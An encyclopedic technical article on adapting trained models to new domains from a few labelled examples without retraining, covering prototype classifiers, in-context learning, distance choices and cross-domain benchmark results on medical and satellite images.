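# Few-shot adaptation to new domains without retraining: prototypes, in-context learning and their limits

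## What it means to adapt a model without retraining

Few-shot adaptation uses a handful of examples to fit a trained machine-learning model to conditions its training did not cover. The usual way is to train the model further on the new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers set by training. Other methods leave the weights alone and use the examples at inference, when the finished model makes predictions. Researchers have applied these methods to hospital scans, wildlife photographs, radio signals and text. The methods differ in how the examples enter the computation, but all depend heavily on what the model learned beforehand.

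### A blood-cell classifier at a second laboratory

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested how well image models sort white blood cells into five types when the pictures come from a different laboratory. They used 15 encoders, networks that turn an input, here a photograph of a single cell, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar cells similar embeddings. Sharma and Tapadiva froze every encoder, keeping its weights at their trained values, and trained a small linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings of one public image collection. On held-out images from that collection, the classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 to 0.997. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each cell type equal weight, however rare. On three collections from other laboratories and microscopes, the scores fell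 by 34 to 72%.

DinoBloom-L, an encoder specialized for blood cells, was the best of the 15 on the original collection. Its score dropped from 0.997 there to 0.552 on images from a Munich laboratory, even though its pretraining had included those images. With the smaller DinoBloom-B, the classifier labeled 57% of the Munich lymphocytes as neutrophils and identified only 16% correctly.

Sharma and Tapadiva gave their classifiers no labelled images from the new laboratories, so what follows is an illustration. Suppose a haematologist in Munich labels five images of each cell type, 25 in all. Adaptation could then go like this:

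1. The frozen encoder turns each of the 25 images into an embedding.
2. A short program averages the five embeddings of each cell type into a single point, the prototype of that type.
3. A new, unlabelled cell image arrives, and the same encoder embeds it.
4. The program assigns the cell to the type whose prototype lies nearest.

No weights change at any step, but there is some reason to expect an improvement. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the main measurable difference between laboratories was a shift in the average value of each embedding feature. This shift puts a boundary drawn at the first laboratory in the wrong place, whereas averages of Munich images shift with the embeddings. In a separate test on 11 encoders, they trained linear classifiers on labelled images from all four collections together. These identified the cell type 89% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing,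 so the frozen embeddings still held most of the information needed to sort the cells. However, that test used far more than five images per type. Similar classifiers could also tell which laboratory an image came from more than 99% of the time, so distances between embeddings reflect the microscope as well as the cell.

*Deep learning classification of nasal anatomical variants on computed tomography* follows the same four steps. It uses BioMedCLIP, an existing medical image encoder, without changing it, and sorts scans by whether an anatomical variant is present, with one prototype for "present" and another for "not present".

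### Domains, support sets and gradient updates

A domain is the set of conditions that data come from, such as an instrument, a place, a population or a style. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) defines it formally as a joint distribution P over inputs and labels, which gives the probability of each pairing of an input x with a label y. One or more source domains supply the training data, and the target domain is the new one that the model is applied to at inference. Domain shift is any difference between source and target.

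The few examples from the target domain form the support set, and an input the model must predict is a query. A task with N classes and K labelled examples of each is an N-way K-shot task, so its support set holds N × K examples. The Munich illustration is 5-way 5-shot. (Some papers, including that of Guo and colleagues, swap the letters and write "K-way N-shot".) Chance accuracy, the score expected from random guessing, is 1/N. Few-shot results are hard to interpret without it, because 50% accuracy is no better than guessing in a 2-way task but ten times chance in a 20-way task. Prediction in the target domain with no support set is zero-shot, which is what Sharma and Tapadiva measured.

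*Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) adds the condition that the support set should be the only labelled information from the target domain that the model ever receives. Standard practice breaks this condition because researchers often pretrain on data from the same domain that later supplies the test tasks. The paper argues that this makes few-shot methods look better than they are.

Training changes a model's weights through gradient updates. A loss function measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest. Each update moves the weights θ a small step in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the step size. Fine-tuning means making these updates on examples from the target domain, to either all the layers or only the last few. Fitting a new linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder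 is a borderline case, because the encoder stays fixed but the classifier's weights are learned by optimisation. Averaging embeddings requires no optimisation.

There are several practical reasons to skip fine-tuning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it usually needs thousands of labelled examples or more. Fifty, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*, consider it too slow and memory-intensive for a system that would have to repeat it for each user's request. With few examples a model may overfit, and Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MedAdaptAgent* that adapting a medical model can raise its score on a small labelled set while lowering it on unseen patients. New training can also erase old abilities, a problem known as forgetting. Privacy is another reason, because hospitals can exchange prototypes without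 exchanging patients' images, as Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Prototype Learning*.

Fine-tuning can still work well where labels are plentiful. When Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a general-purpose encoder on labelled cells from a second laboratory, its macro-F1 on that laboratory's cells rose from 0.497 to 0.778. Its score on the original collection, with a refitted classifier, fell only from 0.987 to 0.982.

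### Four kinds of shift

A model can fail in a new domain for different reasons, and a support set repairs some of these failures more easily than others.

- The inputs look different but the classes are the same. A friend's voice on a bad telephone line is an everyday case. The usual name is covariate shift: the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, does not.
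- The classes are new but the inputs look as they did before. A birdwatcher who can name every bird in the local park meets a species that has just arrived there.
- Both change. The same birdwatcher goes diving and has to tell reef fish apart.
- The rule linking input to label changes. The date 04/05 means 4 May on a British form and 5 April on an American one, though the ink is identical. This is concept shift, in which p(y | x) changes and p(x) need not.

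*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning by Representation Fusion* (2020) formally defines covariate and concept shift. According to *A Survey on Machine Learning from Few Samples* (2020), the source and target share their classes in domain adaptation but have none in common in cross-domain few-shot learning. Guo and colleagues define the cross-domain problem as a change in both the input distribution and the classes, and *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) describes that combination as the harder one.

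Covariate shift alone can substantially reduce a model's performance. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that did worse on radiographs from hospitals outside its training data. Theory partly explains this. If a single classifier could serve both domains well, there is a limit on how far the target error can exceed the source error, and that limit grows with the distance between the two input distributions. Because this is only an upper limit, a distant domain may still be easy. The single-classifier condition fails under concept shift, where the right answer for the same input differs between domains.

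Unlabelled examples cannot reveal a pure concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but their meanings change. British forms without labels would look just like American ones, and only dates labelled with their meanings would reveal the difference. Labels also help when classes become more or less common. Sharma and Tapadiva tried re-centring the embeddings on the average of an unlabelled batch from the new laboratory. This helped when the five cell types were about equally frequent, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 when neutrophils dominated, as they do in real blood, because the batch average then mostly tracked neutrophils. A support set with K labelled examples of every class avoids this problem.

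Real domain shifts usually combine several changes. *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification* tested two training strategies on tissue images from an unseen institution. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for one strategy and from 0.86 to 0.78 for the other. The new institution used a different scanner and staining protocol, and its pathologists followed a different annotation protocol. With 22 test patients and several causes acting at once, the experiment could not show how much each contributed to the drop. A few images labelled by the local pathologists would reflect both the local appearance and the local annotation protocol.

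### Where a support set can act

If the weights stay as they are, the examples can still alter the computation in three places.

One part that can change without retraining is the classifier on top of the embedding, as in the Munich illustration. The encoder processes each image exactly as before, and only the final decision rule is new. This takes little compute, but if the encoder gives two new classes nearly the same embeddings, no choice of prototypes will separate them.

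A method can also adapt the encoder's internal settings. In *Proposal2Adapter*, Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026) use a hypernetwork, a second network that takes a few unlabelled images from the new domain and outputs a small correction to some of the encoder's weight matrices. They mention a new hospital with different scanning conditions as a typical use. This still counts as a fixed-weight method because the stored weights don't change. The hypernetwork computes the correction in one forward pass, with no loss or gradient, and a user can discard it before moving to the next hospital. An earlier method, CNAPs, generates the encoder's internal settings from labelled images.

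The examples can also act through a transformer's activations, the temporary values the network computes while processing an input. Here the examples are part of the input, next to the query. Brown and colleagues did this with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, typically placing 10 to 100 worked examples before the question. The examples influence the answer through attention, the operation that passes information between positions in the input. Their effect lasts only while the input contains them.

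All three routes rest on earlier gradient training in source domains. Kamakshidasan and colleagues trained their hypernetwork episodically, on many small simulated tasks, each with its own support images and queries. For wildlife photographs, the labelled training data came from 212 separate cameras. Fifty and colleagues trained a transformer on few-shot tasks drawn from four large image collections, on top of an encoder that others had pretrained. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models*, identify radio transmitters by tiny hardware flaws in their signals. They trained only about 0.5% of their system's parameters on labelled source signals, and the rest came from GPT-2, an already pretrained language model. Yao (2021), in *Machine learning with limited data*, argues that high performance from fewer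 than 30 examples per class is almost impossible without a further dataset.

It is less clear how much the examples themselves contribute. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model given examples learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training. Accuracy scores alone would not distinguish the two, so a test needs tasks that the pretraining data could not have contained.

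### Two meanings of "in-context"

Papers use the phrase "in-context learning" for two different procedures. In the original sense, from Brown and colleagues, one model processes the examples and the query together. Fifty and colleagues' image classifier also works this way. It joins each support image's embedding to a code for its label, adds the query with a placeholder for its label, and passes the whole sequence through a transformer. What the transformer computes for the query therefore depends on the examples, so texture might decide the answer for one support set and shape for another.

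Zhao and colleagues call their method in-context, although no example ever enters the same input as the query. Their model embeds each support signal separately, averages the embeddings of each transmitter into a prototype, and compares the query with these prototypes. A language model produces part of each embedding, but the support set has no effect on the query's embedding. In *Towards In-context Scene Understanding*, Balažević, Steiner and colleagues (2023) likewise use the term for a method in which a frozen encoder embeds patches of a new image, and the labels of the most similar patches are looked up in a store of annotated images. The lookup uses the attention formula, which makes the distinction slightly less clear, but the encoder still computes the query's features without access to the examples.

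Classification by prototypes or nearest neighbours fails when the frozen embedding does not separate the new classes. A transformer that processes the examples and the query together can, in principle, work out from the examples which features matter, but only if its training taught it to do so for that kind of task. It is clearer to use the name in-context learning only for this joint procedure, and not for classification by prototypes or nearest neighbours, even when a language model supplies the embeddings.

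## Classifying by distance to the average of each class

The four steps in the Munich illustration make up a prototype classifier. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) gave the method its usual form. Many later versions change only the distance or the embeddings that are averaged.

### From support set to prediction

Let f be the encoder, so that f(x) is the embedding of an input x, and let Sₖ be the support examples of class k. The prototype of class k is the mean of their embeddings:

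cₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the examples xᵢ in Sₖ

Here |Sₖ| is the number of examples, which equals K in a K-shot task. To classify a query x, the method measures the squared Euclidean distance from f(x) to each prototype. A softmax then turns these distances into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p(y = k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²)

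Because of the minus sign, the nearest prototype gets the highest probability.

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates. Class A has support examples at (0, 0) and (2, 0), class B at (4, 2) and (4, 4), and the query is at (2, 1).

1. Averaging gives the prototypes (1, 0) for A and (4, 3) for B.
2. The squared distance from the query is 1² + 1² = 2 to A and 2² + 2² = 8 to B.
3. The probability of A is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶), or about 0.998.

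The probability of 0.998 depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every coordinate were half as large, the squared distances would be 0.5 and 2, and the probability of A would fall to 0.82, although A would still be the nearer class. Implementations therefore often divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, to set the scale. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) describes the classifier in this form for two widely used image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2.

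### Training an encoder on simulated tasks

Any encoder can supply the embeddings, but Snell and colleagues trained theirs for the purpose, with episodic training. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a few classes at random from the source classes.
2. From each class, draw some support examples and, from the remaining examples, some queries.
3. Embed the support examples and average them into prototypes.
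4. Embed the queries and compute the loss. For a query x of true class k, it is ‖f(x) − cₖ‖² + log Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²), the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class.
5. Average the loss over the queries and update the encoder's weights by a gradient step.

(The published pseudocode contains a slip: it divides the sum in step 3 by the number of classes in the episode, where the paper's own definition divides by the number of support examples.)

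Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) introduced training in episodes in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, arguing that training conditions should match test conditions. Snell and colleagues matched the number of examples per class between training and testing, but not the number of classes. They got better 5-way results by training on 20-way or 30-way episodes, and conjectured that the harder task forces the encoder to draw finer distinctions.

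The best-known results for prototypical networks are on miniImageNet, a collection of 100 classes of small colour photographs from the much larger ImageNet. The networks were trained on 64 of the classes and tested on 20 others. In 5-way tasks, where chance is 20%, accuracy was 49.42% with one example per class and 68.20% with five. Matching networks (Vinyals and colleagues) had scored 43.40% and 51.09%. The encoder had only four convolutional layers. Two years later, *SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) reached 64.29% and 81.50% with a larger encoder and no episodic training. The test classes also came from the same photograph collection as the training classes, so the benchmark measures transfer to new classes much more than transfer to a new domain.

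Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019) report a higher miniImageNet score in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, 82.16% with one example per class. They advise caution in reading this result because their encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of miniImageNet's test classes.

### A linear classifier with ready-made weights

With squared Euclidean distance, the prototype classifier is a linear classifier. Write z for the query's embedding and expand the square:

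−‖z − cₖ‖² = −z·z + 2cₖ·z − cₖ·cₖ

The term −z·z is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a linear score wₖ·z + bₖ, with weights wₖ = 2cₖ and bias bₖ = −cₖ·cₖ. In the worked example, the score of A is 2z₁ − 1 and the score of B is 8z₁ + 6z₂ − 25. At the query (2, 1), these are 3 and −3. The gap of 6 equals the difference between the squared distances, so the probability is again 0.998. The two scores tie along the line z₁ + z₂ = 4, the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the prototypes.

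The weights come directly from the averages, so adding a sixth cell type to the Munich classifier requires one more average and leaves the other five unchanged. The prototype rule is less flexible than an optimised classifier. It weights squared differences in all embedding coordinates equally, while an optimised classifier can learn to rely on some coordinates and ignore others. Snell and colleagues suggest that a linear rule is enough because the encoder can learn whatever non-linearity the task requires. That is plausible for an encoder trained on episodes like the test tasks, but it is not guaranteed in a new domain.

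### Why the mean is the right summary

The mean has a better claim to represent a class than, say, the median, because it minimises the total squared distance to the examples. The same holds for a wider family of distances, the Bregman divergences. Each one comes from a smooth, strictly convex function φ:

D(z, s) = φ(z) − φ(s) − (z − s)·∇φ(s)

This is the gap at z between φ and the flat surface that touches φ at s. Choosing φ(z) = ‖z‖² gives the squared Euclidean distance. Now let m be the mean of n points z₁, …, zₙ and let s be any other candidate representative. In the sum of D(zᵢ, m) over all points the gradient term disappears, because the deviations zᵢ − m add up to zero. Subtracting the two sums leaves

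Σ D(zᵢ, s) − Σ D(zᵢ, m) = n D(m, s)

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when s = m, so the mean is the best representative for every Bregman divergence. In *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005) built a general family of clustering algorithms on these divergences. Cilingir and Kulis (2019) state in *Prototypical Bregman Networks* that no other divergences have this property, and propose learning φ together with the encoder. Most Bregman divergences are asymmetric, so the order of the arguments matters. As Sony CSL's *Bregman sided and symmetrized centroids* explains, the best representative is always the ordinary mean when it is the second argument, as in the prototype formula, but depends on φ when it is the first.

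Choosing a distance also means assuming a shape for the classes. Snell and colleagues show that the softmax over a Bregman divergence gives the class probabilities of a mixture model with one equally weighted component per class. For squared Euclidean distance, the components are spherical Gaussians with equal variance.

Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, is not a Bregman divergence. Snell and colleagues suspect that this is why it did much worse than Euclidean distance in their experiments. Its limited range may be another cause. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so in a 5-way task a plain softmax cannot give the right class a probability above 1 / (1 + 4e⁻²), about 0.65, even with perfect embeddings. Multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1 raises this limit, and cosine comparisons scaled this way work well in several of the methods below.

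### A displacement common to all points cancels

If a new microscope moves every embedding by the same vector v, each prototype moves by v too, because it is an average of moved points. The query also moves by v, so the difference f(x) − cₖ stays the same, and so do all the distances and probabilities.

If v = (3, 3) in the worked example, the prototypes move to (4, 3) and (7, 6) and the query moves to (5, 4), but the squared distances are still 2 and 8. A linear classifier fitted before the move would keep its old boundary z₁ + z₂ = 4 and assign the query to B, because 5 + 4 = 9, which is greater than 4. The shift that Sharma and Tapadiva found between laboratories was mainly of this kind.

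The shift cancels within each class even if the classes move by different vectors, as long as the queries of each class move with its support examples. The classes may then end up closer together, or merge. The support examples and the queries must also come from the same conditions, which is not always true of radio signals recorded on different days.

### Noise in a small average

The prototype is only an estimate of the true class mean μₖ. For K independent examples, its covariance is Σₖ/K, where Σₖ is the covariance matrix of the class's embeddings. The expected squared length of a random error with mean zero is the trace of its covariance, the sum of the diagonal entries, so

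E‖cₖ − μₖ‖² = tr(Σₖ)/K

In the worked example, the two points of class A have a sample variance of 2 along the first coordinate and 0 along the second, so the estimated trace is 2 and the expected squared error is 1. That is small next to the squared distance of 18 between the prototypes, though two points give only a rough estimate. Going from one example to five removes 80% of the expected squared error, and the next five remove only another 10% of the original error. The gain is smaller if the examples are not independent. For example, averaging five cells from one badly stained slide does not remove the error they share.

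Noise also favours some classes over others. Hou and Sato (2021), in *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification*, work out how much farther a query from class A lies, on average, from B's prototype than from its own:

‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + (tr Σ_B − tr Σ_A)/K

Few-shot prototypes can be biased against the more variable class, which in medicine may well be the diseased one. For a query from class A, the expected squared distance to B's prototype minus the expected squared distance to A's is the squared distance between the true class means plus (tr Σ_B − tr Σ_A)/K, where Σ_A and Σ_B are the class covariances and K is the number of examples per class. The second term is zero if the classes are equally spread out. Suppose instead that the true means are a squared distance of 6 apart, with a trace of 10 for A and 2 for B. With one example per class, the difference is 6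 − 8 = −2, so queries from A are closer on average to B's prototype. With eight examples per class, it is 6 − 1 = 5, so they are closer on average to A's.

### Embedding length

Most available encoders went through ordinary training, which attaches a linear classifier to the encoder and adjusts both until they classify examples from the source classes correctly. The score for a class is w·z, where w is the classifier's weight vector for that class and z is the embedding. Lengthening z without changing its direction widens the gaps between scores. Unlike the episodic loss, the ordinary loss does not pull an embedding towards the average of its class. When Hou and Sato plotted two-dimensional embeddings from both kinds of training, the ordinarily trained ones stretched outwards from the origin along the direction of each class.

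Embeddings of two images from the same class can have nearly the same direction but very different lengths, which can make a classifier that uses Euclidean distance pick the wrong class. Suppose the prototypes are (10, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B, and a query from A has the embedding (1, 0). Its squared distance is 81 to A and 5 to B, so the classifier picks B. Dividing every vector by its own length turns the prototypes into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances become 0 to A and 2 to B, so the classifier picks A.

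Wang and colleagues combined this length normalisation with centring, which subtracts the average embedding of the source classes. Centring alone shifts all embeddings by the same amount, so it doesn't change the distances between them. It matters before normalisation because normalisation keeps only an embedding's direction, which depends on where the origin is. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have almost the same direction, but after subtracting (10, 0) they point in opposite directions. The table gives their 5-way accuracy on miniImageNet, in per cent, with one and five examples per class.

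| Encoder and training | Raw embeddings | Length-normalised | Centred, then normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, ordinary | 33.17 / 63.25 | 48.08 / 66.49 | 49.69 / 66.92 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 56.06 / 78.63 | 60.16 / 79.94 | 62.85 / 80.02 |
| DenseNet-121, ordinary | 57.81 / 80.43 | 61.49 / 81.48 | 64.29 / 81.50 |
| Four-layer network, episodic | 49.56 / 67.79 | 49.55 / 67.84 | 50.12 / 68.51 |

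With two added lines of arithmetic, the small network did as well in the one-shot case after ordinary training as after episodic training. The arithmetic barely helped the encoder trained on episodes, presumably because its training had already made Euclidean distances meaningful. The gains were much smaller with five examples than with one.

Hou and Sato offer an explanation for this last pattern. They derive an upper limit on the error of a two-class prototype classifier, and one of its terms is 4/K times the variance of the squared embedding length within a class. Normalisation sets this term to zero, but the term also shrinks as K grows. In their miniImageNet experiments with a 12-layer network, normalisation raised one-shot accuracy from 46.36% to 59.60% and five-shot accuracy from 73.97% to 77.12%. A linear classifier trained on the support set, using the same encoder, reached 54.54%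 and 76.50%. These results are consistent with the explanation, but the upper limit does not prove that length variance caused the errors.

Normalisation has a drawback under domain shift, because a displacement shared by all the embeddings changes their directions and no longer cancels. Wang and colleagues could centre on the source average because their new classes came from the same photograph collection. At a new laboratory, that average may be in the wrong place. The support set's average is a natural substitute, though a handful of examples gives only a rough estimate of the new domain's average.

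### Unequal spread

Euclidean distance also ignores how widely each class is scattered. Suppose class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along some feature, class B has mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and a query lies at 4. The query is nearer to A's mean, but it is four standard deviations from A's mean and only one and a half from B's, so B is the more sensible answer.

The Mahalanobis distance takes spread into account. Bateni and colleagues use it in a system called Simple CNAPS, in the form

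dₖ(z) = ½ (z − cₖ)ᵀ Qₖ⁻¹ (z − cₖ)

where Qₖ is an estimate of the class's covariance. If Qₖ is the identity matrix, this is half the squared Euclidean distance. The practical difficulty is estimating Qₖ. An embedding usually has hundreds of coordinates, while K examples show variation in at most K − 1 directions, so the raw estimate has no inverse. Simple CNAPS blends it with more stable quantities:

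Qₖ = λₖΣₖ + (1 − λₖ)Σ + βI, with λₖ = K/(K + 1)

Here Σₖ is the covariance of the class's own support examples, Σ is the covariance of the whole support set, and βI adds a constant to the diagonal so that the inverse exists. With one example per class, Σₖ is zero and λₖ is ½. With five examples, the class's own covariance has a weight of 5/6.

Bateni and colleagues changed only the distance in their system and compared average accuracy over 13 image collections. Accuracy was 72.2% with the Mahalanobis distance, 69.6% with squared Euclidean distance, 68.3% with cosine similarity and 61.9% with the dot product. The Mahalanobis distance had an advantage with as few as four examples per class, which is surprising because a covariance estimate from four points must be poor. This is probably partly because they trained the system with this distance, so its embeddings suit it. The system also adjusts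 its encoder to each support set. The 2.6-point gain over squared Euclidean distance may therefore not carry over to an arbitrary frozen encoder.

The formula also omits the logarithm of the determinant of Qₖ, which a full comparison of Gaussian densities would include. Without that term, a very widely scattered class counts as close to almost everything.

Linear discriminant analysis instead estimates spread from the plentiful source data. It looks for directions in which class means differ a lot relative to the variation within classes, and projects all embeddings onto them before averaging. Hou and Sato tested it on FC100, a set of small photographs in which the test classes belong to different categories from the training classes. One-shot accuracy was 31.60% with raw embeddings, 40.34% with length normalisation, and 50.97% with discriminant analysis followed by normalisation. On miniImageNet,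 the projection added less than one point to normalisation alone. Of the four collections they used, FC100 had the largest within-class variation relative to the differences between classes, so it had the most to gain. The method assumes that whatever varies uninformatively in the source domain also does so in the target domain. A new scanner may add variation that a projection learned from source data would not remove.

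### Keeping the examples instead of averaging them

None of these corrections helps when a class consists of separate clusters. Suppose an encoder places one disease at (0, 0), another at (10, 0) and healthy tissue at (5, 1), and the support set labels both diseases "diseased". The prototype for "diseased" is then (5, 0), beside the healthy tissue and far from every diseased example. Hou and Sato acknowledge this limitation but point out that with only 25 or so labelled examples, someone can check the labels and split such a class. That works if the user notices the problem, which is harder with two examples of a class than with twenty. Another option is to compute several prototypes per class, though this needs an extra clustering step.

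Matching networks avoid the problem by keeping every example. The prediction for a query is a weighted vote:

ŷ = Σ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

Each label yᵢ is a vector with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 elsewhere, and the weights a(x, xᵢ) are a softmax over the cosine similarities between the query and the support examples. Vinyals and colleagues note that this rule includes nearest-neighbour classification as a special case, in which only the closest examples have nonzero weight. If we replace cosine similarity with squared Euclidean distance, the query in the worked example is at distances 5 and 1 from the two A examples and 5 and 13 from the two B examples. The vote then gives A a probability of 0.982, close to the prototype result. The two methods are identical when each class has one example and both use the same distance measure.

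In the disease example, a query at (0, 0) matches its own cluster and gets the right label. But a single mislabelled or unusual example can now decide the label of any query near it, whereas averaging would dilute its effect. Memory use also grows with the support set.

Vinyals and colleagues also tried a version in which the embeddings of each example and the query depend on the whole support set. This is closer to in-context learning in the strict sense, and it raised one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 41.2% to 44.2%. It made no difference on Omniglot, an easier dataset of handwritten characters.

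Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, add a second source of evidence, the names of the classes. They use CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on images and their captions so that an image and a matching text get similar embeddings. CLIP can classify an image with no examples by comparing it with a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. Tip-Adapter adds a vote from stored support examples to these text scores:

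scores = f Wᵀ + α Σ exp(−β(1 − f·fᵢ)) yᵢ

Here f is the query's embedding, the rows of W are the text embeddings of the classes, and fᵢ and yᵢ are the embedding and label of a stored example. The constant β sets how quickly a vote shrinks with distance, and α sets how much weight the votes get relative to the text embeddings. Since all embeddings have length 1, 1 − f·fᵢ is half the squared Euclidean distance.

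On ImageNet, with 16 examples for each class, this raised accuracy from 60.33% for text alone to 62.03%. Training a linear classifier on the same examples gave only 56.13%, worse than using no examples. Accuracy also depended on α, which sets the balance between text and examples. With α at 4 instead of the best value of 1, accuracy fell to 59.14%, below text alone. Replacing the 16 stored examples of each class with their average, a single prototype, still gave 61.45%, about two thirds of the gain.

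The gain was far larger where web captions are a poor guide. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land cover, Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 33 points over text alone. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) applies CLIP to images even further from typical web images. It recognises vibrations along an optical fibre, such as digging or footsteps, from signals converted into images. With six event types, text alone scored 16.67%, exactly chance, because CLIP put nearly everything into one class. Adding 128 stored examples per class raised accuracy to 86.40% without any training. The frozen image encoder separated the events well, even though the text encoder could not match them to their names. The researchers also used up to 77 more labelled images per class to choose α and β.

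Adjusting the stored embeddings by gradient steps, with both encoders still frozen, reached 96.81% with 128 examples per class but only 16.76% with one. The low one-example result may be due to the score weighting. The text scores were cosine similarities multiplied by 100, and α was fixed at 0.5. Before any training, a single stored example could therefore add at most 0.5 to a class's score, which a difference of more than 0.005 in text similarity would outweigh. The few examples had to overcome a strong, mistaken preference already present in CLIP.

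## How image recognition degrades as the new domain grows more distant

A prototype classifier depends on the embeddings it averages, and most image encoders are trained on everyday photographs. Accuracy falls as the new images look less like those photographs. Few-shot methods work well on images of crop leaves, but they score close to chance on chest X-rays, and fine-tuning hardly helps.

### Four image collections, from leaves to X-rays

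Guo and colleagues built the usual test of this, a benchmark called BSCD-FSL (Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning). They judge a collection's distance from ordinary photographs by three criteria: whether the images have perspective, whether they show natural scenes, and whether they are in colour. From nearest to farthest, the collections are:

- CropDiseases, colour photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. These meet all three criteria, though the subject is narrow.
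- EuroSAT, satellite images of land cover. They show natural scenes in colour, but a view from straight above has no perspective.
- ISIC2018, close-up images of skin lesions. They are in colour, with neither perspective nor a natural scene.
- ChestX, chest X-rays sorted by disease. They meet none of the criteria.

Every encoder in the main comparison was a ResNet-10, a small convolutional network, trained on the training classes of miniImageNet. Episodic methods, such as prototypical and matching networks, trained the encoder on simulated few-shot tasks. Transfer methods trained it as an ordinary classifier, then either froze it and fitted a linear classifier to the support set, or fine-tuned it on the support set. The comparison tested all methods on 5-way tasks with 5, 20 or 50 labelled examples per class, using 600 random tasks for each setting.

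Although the episodic methods' training imitated this kind of task, they trailed simple fine-tuning by 12.8 points on average. Matching networks averaged 50.2% over all collections and support sizes, below the 54.0% of a linear classifier fitted on top of an encoder with random weights. Guo and colleagues also tried scaling and shifting features during training, a technique meant to help with domain shift, but it lowered the average of all three methods they combined it with. They suggest that episodic training fits the encoder to tasks made from the source classes, which helps on similar tasks and hurts on others.

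Prototypical networks were the best of the episodic methods, averaging 59.8%, about 7.5 points behind fine-tuning all layers. An ordinarily trained encoder, frozen and topped with a linear classifier, averaged 64.2%, so updating the encoder on target examples accounted for only about 3 of those 7.5 points.

MAML, an episodic method that learns a starting point for fine-tuning, ran out of memory with 50 examples per class. Its published average of 38.75% equals the average obtained by counting the four missing results as zero. MAML averaged 58.1% over the eight settings it completed, so using the lower figure overstates the gap between it and the other methods.

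### The same test with stronger encoders

ResNet-10 is very small by present standards. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, the pair of image and text encoders behind Tip-Adapter, on the same four collections in *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning*. Of the existing methods they tested, LoRA scored best. It adds a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, to each of the encoder's attention matrices and fits it to the support set by gradient steps. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy in per cent, where chance is 20. The first four rows come from Guo and colleagues and the last two from Zhao and colleagues.

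| Method | Crops | Satellite | Skin | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, random weights, linear classifier | 69.7 | 58.0 | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| ResNet-10, episodic training, prototypes | 79.7 | 73.3 | 39.6 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-10, ordinary training, frozen, linear classifier | 87.5 | 75.7 | 43.6 | 25.4 |
| ResNet-10, ordinary training, fine-tuned | 89.3 | 79.1 | 48.1 | 26.0 |
| CLIP, Tip-Adapter | 92.6 | 84.5 | 44.1 | 23.8 |
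| CLIP, LoRA fine-tuning | 96.2 | 92.6 | 50.7 | 24.4 |

Accuracy falls from left to right in every row, so the three criteria predict difficulty well for this kind of task. Over six years, better encoders raised accuracy a lot on crops and satellite images, a little on skin lesions, and not at all on X-rays.

The methods in the two CLIP rows used class names as well as images. Replacing the names with descriptions written by a language model raised LoRA's score by another 3.9 points on skin lesions but only 0.4 on X-rays. Zhao and colleagues list Tip-Adapter among their fine-tuning baselines without stating whether they adjusted its stored embeddings by gradient steps, so its row is not a reliable measure of how CLIP performs without such steps.

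Zhao and colleagues provide a better comparison of frozen and fine-tuned encoders by listing four methods both with and without gradient steps on the target examples. All four start from a vision transformer pretrained without labels and then train it on source photographs. With five examples per class, fine-tuning on the target raised their average accuracies by 1.0 to 2.0 points. AttnTemp, the best of the four without fine-tuning on the target, averaged 66.6%, slightly above LoRA on CLIP at 66.0%.

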